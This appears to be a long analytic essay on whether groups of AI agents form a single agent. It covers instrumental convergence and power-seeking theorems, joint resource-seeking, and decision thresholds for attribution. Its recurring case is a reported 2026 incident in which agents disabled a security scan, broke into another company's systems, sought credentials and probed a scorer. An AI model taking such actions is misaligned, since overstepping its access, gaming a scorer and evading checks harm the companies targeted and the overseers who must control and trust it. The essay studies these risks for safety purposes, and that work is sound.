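### Applying the test after an incident

An investigator can apply the predictive test by rebuilding the incident in a sandbox and changing one thing at a time. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that anyone can read the interactions of agents that work in natural language, which makes candidate goals easier to find. But what agents write about "our mission" is only a source of hypotheses. The investigator should write down the rival explanations and what each predicts before starting the replays.

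Suppose eight coding agents switch off the security scan, which delays each agent's work, and one of them coordinates the effort. Each agent may want to avoid its own delays, the coordinator may want the scan off and the others may follow its orders, or the group as a whole may have the goal of switching it off.

| Change in the replay | If each agent wants to avoid delays | If it is the coordinator's goal | If it is the group's goal |
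|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the coordinator | The delayed agents resume the effort | The effort ends | Other agents take over the coordination |
| Exempt half the agents from the scan | The exempt agents lose interest | The exempt agents still follow orders | The exempt agents keep helping |
| Do both | Only the delayed agents resume | The effort ends | Exempt and delayed agents both resume |
| Block the usual way of switching it off | The delayed agents look for another way | The coordinator assigns a search for another way | All the agents join the search |

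Changing the members' incentives is a more informative test of whether a group has its own goal than removing its coordinator. If the effort resumes without the coordinator, this may only mean that each agent had its own reason to continue. The attack on Hugging Face can't serve as a natural experiment in removing coordinators, because its main coordinators stopped at the same time as many other agents. When the incentives are changed, any agents exempted from an incentive have to know that they are exempt, or they can't adjust their behavior.

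Even if exempt agents keep helping, each may just be aiming to help its peers. The investigator can check this by exempting all eight, so that nobody needs help. If the agents still turn off the scan, the cause could be a group goal or just a habit. Blocking the usual method helps distinguish the two, since agents acting out of habit will tend to repeat the command that no longer works, while agents pursuing a goal will try something else.

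The investigator should replay each change several times and also run replays in which nothing changes. Some replays should remove a randomly chosen agent instead of the coordinator, in case losing any agent has the same effect. The investigator can then count how often each explanation predicted the outcome. They should save a few kinds of change for the end, because an explanation adjusted to fit the early replays may fail on new ones.

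### Mistaking someone else's goal for the group's

It is easy to mistake a leader's goal for the group's. In the voting simulation, a country whose dictator is a randomly chosen citizen acts on that citizen's preferences, so an observer who saw only one draw might think the country had a clear national goal. But the goal would change with the next draw. With AI agents, an investigator can test for this by replacing the lead agent with one that has different instructions. If the group follows its new leader, the old goal was the leader's. If it resists or works around the new leader, it may have a goal of its own, although its members may also just be following their original prompts.

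A group's goal is also easy to confuse with its designer's. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone replaces with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the goal of a comfortable room belongs to the thermostat together with its designers. Similarly, a customer-support pipeline may produce helpful replies only because its developer wanted them and chose the steps accordingly.

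But it can also be a mistake to leave the designers out. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process. Suppose a company retrains its coding agents every week and rewards them for finishing quickly. In a one-day replay, the agents might give up once the operator blocks their way of switching off the scan. Over several weeks of retraining, they could learn another way to switch it off. The investigator would then find a goal only by testing the agents together with the company's training.

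## Judging the risk of power-seeking without a single goal

A group of AI agents may show no goal of its own on any test and still collect passwords, money or computing power that nobody meant it to have. The usual reason to expect this of AI systems is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. But the thesis is about single agents, so evaluators need to know how much of it applies to a group that may not be a single agent.

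### The argument for a single agent

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them, including drives to improve themselves and to clarify their goals. The transcript of a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a program that has to play both chess and checkers. To choose between them, it must decide how much each is worth, and it can use a utility function to do this.

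*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five means that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, getting better technology and getting more resources. For example, an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would have to stop if someone switched it off.

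Broken into premises, the argument mostly fits a loose collective badly:

| Premise | Does it assume one agent? | What changes in a loose collective |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a goal that extends into the future | Yes, with a long horizon | Each member's goal may end with its task |
| It keeps that goal | Yes, with stable preferences | Members come and go, bringing different goals |
| Certain means would help with almost any goal | No | Nothing, since this can hold for each member separately |
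| The agent recognises this and plans accordingly | Yes | There may be no plan for the whole |
| Getting the means is worth the cost | Yes, because the same agent pays and benefits | One member may pay while another benefits |

Bostrom points out that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so the survival of any one copy may not matter much to them. A population of such agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and counting them by their final values could make more sense than counting them by their bodies or memories. Counted this way, a hundred short-lived copies that pass on the same goal could together meet the first two premises, though none does alone. Bostrom also warns that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that face rivals of similar power, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalry changes the argument.

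### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

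V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. A state therefore has more power if it lets the agent earn more later reward, on average, across those reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Here, "tend to" means that if we reassign any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the assignments favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer.

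In a toy example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can stay permanently in four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. If the agent cares about its long-run average reward, shutting down is best only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four. When the rewards are randomly reshuffled among these states, that happens one time in four. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) accordingly proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reshuffled versions, whereas the original result guaranteed only half. It suggests that in a game like Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for perhaps one reward function in a million.

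*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this tendency comes from symmetries in the environment, so an agent can have it without any human-like appetite for power. But the proofs cover one agent with one reward function and an optimal policy, and other agents can appear only as part of its environment. The more alarming claim, that agents with a long horizon will accumulate resources at others' expense, is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues draw from their results.

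### Objections that apply even to one agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help with many goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue them.
- Many agents are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The first claim does not establish the second. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

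Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent by counting reshuffled rewards. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could mathematically have had those two values swapped, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being a robber. Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to go to Dreamland and stay there. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

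This objection seems right about the theorems, but Thorstad's reasons for optimism about training are weaker. One is that GPT-4o refused, and gave good moral reasons, when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. But models can state good principles without following them consistently. For example, during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an agent vetoed a manipulative email while working from a hacked system.

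Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an agent would do if its desires were completely random. It would be equally likely to prefer either of two actions. With more actions or several stages of choice, three biases appear. The agent leans towards actions whose results are more certain, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Because of the third bias, an agent that could take one of five prizes, offered one a day, would typically let the first go, since it would prefer one of the others four times out of five. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. The third bias would also lead the agent towards playing Russian roulette if the safe option ended the game and surviving let it choose again.

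Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to a goal it has.

Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources first. Defenders of the thesis can reply that, in the real world, resources gained early can serve almost any later purpose, so an agent with plenty of time should gather them first. This reply is plausible for an agent that plans over years, but not for one with an hour to deliver the milk.

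### Why a loose collective might be safer

The more a collective resembles the milk deliverer, the less reason there is to expect it to seek power. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, advanced AI is many services, each with a limited job such as translating a document or designing a chip. No service needs goals about what happens next month, and the services together need no common scale for comparing outcomes. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes the model to suggest that advanced AI need not be agentic or power-seeking by default, but adds that there may be pressures in that direction.

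One such pressure is that customers want whole projects done, which gives developers a reason to join services together. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that markets in AI services might give rise to group agents. If they do, very general abilities could be spread across a network before any single system has them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* cites Drexler's own work, among other sources, for the risk of an accidental "super-agent".

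The July 2026 attack also shows that limited tasks are not enough to prevent power-seeking. Each agent had one task and a finite budget, and hundreds of them still broke into another company's systems. The attack doesn't refute Drexler's model, because the agents were general-purpose models rather than the narrow services he describes. But it does show that an agent can seek someone else's credentials for a task that will end within days. Short tasks may do more to limit how long agents seek power, and for what purpose, than to stop them from seeking it.

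### Five agents that need the same access

Members of a collective can have reason to seek the same means together even if they want different things. Suppose five agents have different tasks, and each scores 100 points if it succeeds. Each has a 20% chance of success, which would rise to 60% with access to a restricted system. They can get access only if all five help, and each agent that helps loses 10 points.

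If all five can use the access, each gains 40 points on average and gives up 10, so each is 30 points better off. This holds even if they don't share a final goal or care about one another. If only one agent, chosen at random afterwards, can use the access, each has a one-in-five chance of gaining 40 points, for an expected gain of 8. Since each gives up 10, each expects to lose 2 overall, and none has reason to help. Helping is worthwhile only if an agent has more than a 25% chance of being able to use the access. If two of the five could use it, each would have a 40% chance and would expect to gain 6 points overall.

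So agents that seek the same means act together when they can share those means, such as a password or a discovery about how a scorer works. They are more likely to become rivals when they can't share them, as with a fixed computing budget. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about the scorer, which any number of them could have used.

Even when sharing is possible, an agent that helps while another holds back loses 10 points and gains nothing. Helping is worthwhile only if the chance that all four others will help is above 25%. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 71% likely to help. In a group of 50 that all had to help, the figure would be about 97%. The more agents a plan requires, the more it depends on some way to make promises and check that others keep them.

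Free-riding becomes possible when fewer than five are needed. Suppose three helpers are enough and all five can use the access:

| Other agents that help | This agent's gain if it helps | Its gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 30 | 40 |

Each agent now does best if three others do the work. It has reason to help only if there is more than a 25% chance that exactly two others will, which would make its own help decisive. If the agents can't agree on who should help, one stable outcome is that nobody does. In another, each helps about 71% of the time and the group wins access in about 86% of cases. Free-riding makes joint power-seeking less reliable but doesn't prevent it. Investigators of the July attack saw no sign of free-riding, which suggests that the agents cared somewhat about their peers or didn't calculate this closely.

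### How selection can replace a plan

Agents may also come to gather resources without calculating that it would help them. Suppose one in ten of a company's agent teams collects extra credentials, and that this helps it finish tasks. The company decides which teams to copy only by the tasks they finish, and it makes twelve copies of a team that collects credentials for every ten of an ordinary team. After 10 rounds of copying, about 41% of the teams would collect credentials, and after 20 rounds about 81%. The teams don't need to plan far ahead or have stable preferences for this to happen.

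Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form, which assumes that copies inherit the trait unchanged, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies made, and a bar marks an average. In the example, the covariance is 0.018 and the average number of copies is 1.02, so the share of teams that collect credentials rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round.

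*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, reward depended on the hidden quality of an action. The researchers added a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about how to get reward instead of just learning each task. Such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided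 the training is diverse enough. Gaining extra access is also useful in many environments, so the same pressure could favour it, but that extends the argument beyond reward-seeking.

These works are about training individual models. Selection among groups requires someone to copy or keep whole groups, for instance by reusing whichever team set-up finished the most tasks. The message board in July 2026 gave little opportunity for this because agents disappeared when their runs ended. But training had already shaped the habits the agents brought to the board, including their readiness to improvise channels.

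Selection can also favour restraint. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), when people choose which agents to copy based on their behaviour, which ways of resolving conflicts between objectives persist depends on what the environment rewards. If the company made fewer copies of teams it caught with extra credentials, and caught enough of them, the covariance would become negative and the habit would decline. The supporting experiments used small neural networks and, according to the paper, don't show whether deployed language models work the same way.

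### Processes that no one controls

Competition can keep a pattern going even as the agents involved change. Andrew Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It doesn't much matter who is in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade that person alone.

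Critch's main example is the "Production Web", an imagined economy in which companies hand over management to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, faster than regulators can follow, and eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which software replaces managers first and another in which it replaces engineers first. They all end the same way, because any company that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles and the structure of the market explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

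Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent, so the argument doesn't depend on a group goal. It does depend on restraint putting companies at a competitive disadvantage. But a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully and produce as efficiently as its competitors, and it isn't obvious why it would then use its resources against those shareholders' interests. Careful companies will shrink if the disadvantage is large, but if it is small they can survive, and the argument is much weaker.

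The Production Web is a scenario, but experiments have produced something similar on a small scale. When agents in Shen and colleagues' consulting teams objected to a job, their teams carried on without them, so the job didn't depend on any particular member's willingness. However, the researchers had set the teams' goals, so this shows only that a group can continue without members who object, not that it will start gathering power by itself.

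### Evidence and remedies

After an incident, the records may show many agents collecting access at once. Each may have sought it for its own task, the access may have served a goal of the group, or competition may have rewarded the agents that collected the most. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an operator may be unable to tell a mistake shared by copies of one model from genuine agreement, so the number of agents involved is little evidence of which explanation is right.

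Finding out which agents lost points and which gained them is more informative. Suppose only one of the five agents, known in advance, can use the access, and its success is worth 200 points. The access then adds 80 points, while the five agents give up 50 in total to get it, so an agent that cared about the group's total score would go ahead. But the four other agents would each lose 10 points. If they cared only about their own scores, they would refuse unless the fifth agent could make up their losses, for example by helping with their tasks later. An investigator who finds that they helped anyway should therefore look for promises to make up their losses before concluding that the group had a goal. Agents that want to help their peers would also behave this way, so the replays described earlier are still necessary.

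Other observations can help separate the explanations:

| What happens | Separate agents | A group with its own goal | A competitive process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets the access its task requires | They stop collecting | The group continues if its goal requires more | Collecting continues if it still brings an advantage |
| Members finish their tasks | They have no further use for the access | Others keep it for the group | Whoever takes over the role uses it |
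| New members have tasks that don't require access | They don't seek it | They help if they adopt the group's goal | They seek it if their role rewards it |
| Competition eases | Little changes | Little changes | Collecting slows down |

The remedy partly depends on the explanation. Credentials that expire quickly and give access to only one system would help in all three cases, so an operator can introduce them without knowing which explanation is right. If the agents are acting separately, the operator can also change what they stand to gain. In the five-agent example, suppose better tools raised each agent's chance of success without access from 20% to 55%. The access would then add only 5 points, less than the 10 points an agent loses by helping, so the agents would have no reason to seek it. This might not work on a group with a goal of its own, because the group could want the access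 for something other than its members' tasks. The operator would then also have to remove the channels and shared stores that let members coordinate and pass the goal on.

If competition is driving the behaviour, shutting down the worst offenders makes room for others to behave the same way. Critch argues for both giving agents stronger preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them. Inside one company, reducing the pressure could mean no longer choosing between teams on speed alone. A reply to *Physics of RL* similarly suggests rewarding reward-seeking models for staying on task as well as for results, though only as a stopgap. Between companies, no single operator can reduce the pressure, because one that restrains its own agents may lose business to those that don't.

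## Weighing the cost of each mistake

After running every available test, an investigator may still think there is only a 30% chance that a collective is one agent. Someone nevertheless has to decide how to test it, what to expect from it and whom to blame for the harm it does. Over-attribution is treating a collective as one agent when it is not one. Under-attribution is treating it as separate agents when it is in fact one. The cost of each mistake depends on the decision:

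| Decision | Cost of over-attribution | Cost of under-attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers pay for a large group test when cheaper tests would have done | Testers miss something the agents can do only together |
| Prediction | Investigators look for a shared plan or a ringleader that doesn't exist | An operator removes a few agents, and the rest carry on with the plan |
| Blame | The people in charge escape because "the collective did it" | One agent takes the penalty, and the group that did the harm continues |

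The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives reason to worry about both mistakes. Testing the agents individually would probably have underestimated what they could do together. But stopping the main coordinator in the belief that it ran the whole attack would have left most of the organising in place.

In testing, wrongly treating a group of AI agents as one agent usually does less harm than wrongly treating them as separate, because a group test can find faults even in a collective that has no goals of its own. In assigning blame, the same mistake usually does more harm, because few AI collectives have money or a lasting address, and a victim who can claim only from the collective may get nothing.

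### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the collective is one agent, Cₒ the cost of over-attribution and Cᵤ the cost of under-attribution. Each cost is the extra loss compared with classifying the collective correctly. Treating the collective as one agent is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)Cₒ. Treating it as separate agents is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pCᵤ. Treating it as one agent is therefore better when

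(1 − p)Cₒ < pCᵤ

which rearranges to

p > Cₒ / (Cₒ + Cᵤ)

Medicine has the same rule as a model of how doctors should decide, although they have not widely used it in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with Cᵤ and H with Cₒ gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

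The rule also appears in legal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, the threshold is 0.5.

### A worked example

Suppose p = 0.3. The costs in this table are illustrative:

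| Decision | Cₒ | Cᵤ | Threshold | Expected cost of treating it as one agent | Expected cost of treating it as separate agents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1 | 20 | About 0.05 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | One agent |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | Separate agents |
| Blame | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Separate agents |

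Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so each row can use its own units. With the costs fixed, the verdicts change with p as follows:

| p | Testing | Prediction | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Separate agents | Separate agents | Separate agents |
| 0.3 | One agent | Separate agents | Separate agents |
| 0.6 | One agent | One agent | Separate agents |
| 0.95 | One agent | One agent | One agent |

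The costs can also change the decision. At p = 0.3, treating the collective as one agent is better whenever Cᵤ is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times Cₒ. Testers therefore only have to show that missing a joint capability would be more than 2.3 times as bad as running an unnecessary group test, not 20 times as bad. If Cₒ were 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the group test needed agents from several companies, the threshold for p would rise to 0.33. Separate tests would then be slightly better, with an expected cost of 6 against 7. For blame, the decision would change only if Cᵤ rose from 1 to more than 21.

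This makes classification depend on purpose, but less so than letting each profession define "agent" for itself. All three decisions use the same p and differ only in their threshold. A realist, who thinks the collective either is one agent or isn't, can therefore accept that testers should treat it as one while a court should not.

A threshold doesn't determine how many mistakes of each kind people will make. William Blackstone said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many lawyers read this as a 91% threshold for conviction. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, points out that this threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, because the ratio also depends on which cases come to court. Similarly, if a regulator had 100 collectives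 that each had a 30% chance of being one agent, it would test all of them as groups and be wrong about roughly 70. That would still be the right policy, because the losses from those mistakes would total about 70, compared with about 600 if it tested every agent separately.

### The argument from inductive risk

The rule is a precise form of an older argument about science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

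Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. With any given test, scientists can reduce false positives only by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a more accurate test, such as a larger study. In an example from Douglas's later work, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks to miss as few real ones as possible.

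*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning, taking as its example a challenge to predict people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that these outcomes are hard to predict, social policy may be less effective than it could be. If they wrongly conclude that they are easy to predict, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help. The paper concludes that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgments.

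Douglas adds that inductive risk arises well before the final conclusion, when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret them. For example, an investigator reading an AI collective's messages has to decide whether "please check the login code" is an order or a request. Reading every ambiguous message as an order makes the collective look more like one agent, and a court that sees only the final value of p can't correct for this.

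### Keeping belief and action apart

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but not a child, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both would be too strict for the monkey. If scientists report a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use the vaccine based on how bad a mistake would be for their patient.

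Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object to letting social costs influence scientific conclusions. They argue that this invites wishful thinking and can end debates before the evidence has settled them. For instance, an investigator who thought it important to hold developers responsible might demand too much evidence that a collective has its own goals. People also disagree about social values, so adding them makes consensus harder to reach.

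These objections count against letting costs affect p, but the threshold rule doesn't require that. As Uygun Tunç and Tunç note, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. A doctor who treats a patient for malaria at a probability of 20% doesn't believe the patient has it. Likewise, testers can treat a collective as one agent while thinking that it probably isn't one. They should report that they tested it as a unit and give their estimate of p separately. Otherwise a developer could present the choice of test to a court as a finding that the collective was an agent, though a p of 0.3 is far below the threshold for blame.

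Rudner objected to the proposal that scientists report only probabilities, because saying that p is 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that p is 0.3, and accepting that hypothesis could also be a harmful mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that the difficulties with this view might be fatal. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgments in practice, partly because advice has to take some particular form. An incident form that asks for "number of agents" would force whoever fills it in to make such a judgment.

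Jeffrey's division of labour suits borderline collectives better than Rudner's single verdict, because testers and courts will use the same findings and face very different consequences from a mistake. But it can't remove value judgments from the smaller choices that Douglas describes. An investigator can only state those judgments, for example by reporting how p would change if the doubtful messages were counted as requests.

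### Doubts about p

People may disagree about p even when they agree about the evidence. Suppose one investigator starts with p = 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) and another with p = 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7). A replay then gives a result that is four times as likely if the collective has a goal of its own. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9 and 12 to 7, so their new values of p are about 0.31 and 0.63. With the illustrative costs, they still agree about testing, since both values are above 0.05, and about blame, since both are below 0.9. They disagree only about prediction, so they need to settle their difference only for that decision.

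Multiplying the odds like this for each new piece of evidence works only if the pieces are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If the first records someone who looks like the defendant, the second will probably record the same person, so its image adds little. Similarly, if a hundred copies of one model all write "we", that is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

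Sometimes no particular value of p is defensible. The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey discusses, doesn't require one. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, testers would compare 1 with 20 and treat the collective as one agent, while a court would compare 9 with 1 and treat it as separate agents, the same verdicts as before. But minimax ignores how likely each outcome is, so testers would also have to treat two programs that almost certainly never interact as one agent. Jeffrey considers the rule too pessimistic for general use. Other precautionary rules can also do without an exact p.

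A harder problem is that there may be no fact about whether the group is one agent, and so nothing for p to measure. Suppose investigators know everything that a thousand agents did, and disagree only because some use List's conditions for group agency and others use Pettit's stricter test. A p of 0.3 would then express how far they favour one definition over the other, and no replay could change it. They can avoid this by estimating the probability of something more specific. An operator can ask how likely other agents are to take over if the coordinator is gone, and a tester can ask how likely a group test is to find a failure that single tests would miss. Both questions have answers even if "is it one agent?" doesn't. Because the questions differ, testers and operators may need different values of p as well as different thresholds.

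A high p isn't always enough for blame, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imagined case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. A prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict on that basis alone. The attack on Hugging Face was similar, since over 90% of the agents already on the message board joined in. An agent chosen at random from that group would pass a 0.9 threshold, but nobody should conclude that it took part without reading its transcript.

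Philosophers disagree about why such statistics seem insufficient. Some think the intuition is just a bias towards traditional evidence like eyewitness testimony. Others, including Dale Nance, argue that a court shouldn't find someone liable when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. That explanation fits AI agents well, because their operators can usually keep full records. Günther (2026) still defends the threshold approach in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise the expected "justice costs" of their decisions.

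### When the label affects the costs

The formula assumes that p and the costs are independent, which isn't always true. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of recurrent blood clots. Doctors diagnose a recurrence only when a scan shows a new clot, but a new clot is also the harm that treatment should prevent. The classic formula would count the clot twice, in the probability of disease and in the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the patient's predisposition to clots as given and ask how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. If patients value the outcomes equally, the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. For example, if a drug does as much harm as two clots per 100 patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%.

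Testers could make the same mistake if they define a collective as one agent whenever separate tests would miss something important. The chance of a joint failure is then already part of p. If they also reduce Cᵤ because a joint failure might not happen, they count that chance twice and understate the danger. It is safer to drop the label and estimate the chance of a joint failure directly. Suppose a joint failure would cost 20, and a group test costs 1 and would let the developer prevent 80% of such failures. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a joint failure is above 1/(0.8 × 20), or about 6%.

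Labels can also change what people and agents do. If courts excuse developers whenever a collective counts as one agent, developers have a reason to build collectives that look like a single agent. A court that took those future cases into account might set Cₒ for blame at 19 instead of 9, which would raise the threshold to 0.95. If agents addressed as a swarm begin to act like one, treating a collective as one agent could also raise p. There would then be no single p to put into the formula, and the decision-maker would have to work out the consequences of each choice separately.

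### Options between the two

Decision-makers often have more than two choices. For example, testers could connect a small sample of the agents instead of all of them. Suppose the loss from this is 0.3 if the collective isn't one agent and, on average, 5 if it is, because a small test may miss what a larger one would find. If the losses for the other options stay the same, the small test is the best choice when p is between about 0.02 and 0.12. At p = 0.05, its expected loss is about 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the full group test and 1 for separate tests. At p = 0.3, the full test is still best.

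American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence," for some especially weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this might correspond to a probability of 0.75 to 0.8. A regulator could require that standard for suspending a whole collective, and a stricter one for any finding that would excuse its developer.

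### When to keep investigating

Another option is to find out more before deciding. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a 1980 version of the medical model that has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and has reason to test further in between. But *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* points out that testing is never rational if every test costs more than a mistake would.

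An investigation is also useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a set of replays gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the collective is one agent. Starting from p = 0.3, the result "one agent" would raise p to about 0.63, and the opposite result would lower it to about 0.10. For prediction, the two results lead to different choices. The expected cost would fall from 1.5 to 1, so the replays are worth up to 0.5. Neither result would change the decision about testing or blame, so the replays are worth nothing for those purposes. They would have to be right at least 90% of the time to change the decision about testing, and over 95% of the time to change the one about blame.

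For testing, knowing for certain whether the collective is one agent would save at most 0.7, the expected cost of running the group test. If finding out costs more than that, the testers should just run the group test.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators can miss at first. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days on it, working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They received another 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the message board. They went back to the investigation twice and revised their report substantially each time. They estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. That is a lot to spend on deciding how to run a routine test, but it could be a small amount for deciding who is responsible for a major break-in.

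A single new fact can outweigh all the earlier evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a probability model of the case of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two sons. On the trial evidence, the model gives a probability of guilt of about 0.70. New evidence that one of the boys had been ill reduces it to less than 0.005. An investigator who has found many signs that a collective acted as one should therefore look for the fact that would best explain them away, such as an identical instruction in every agent's prompt.

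Waiting for more evidence can also do harm, and how much depends on the decision. A developer can postpone a launch until the tests are finished, and a court can usually wait for better evidence if someone preserves the records. But an operator whose agents are breaking into another company's systems can't wait for replays, and has to decide what to shut down using an estimate of p based on the first hour of evidence.

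## Taking precautions while agency is uncertain

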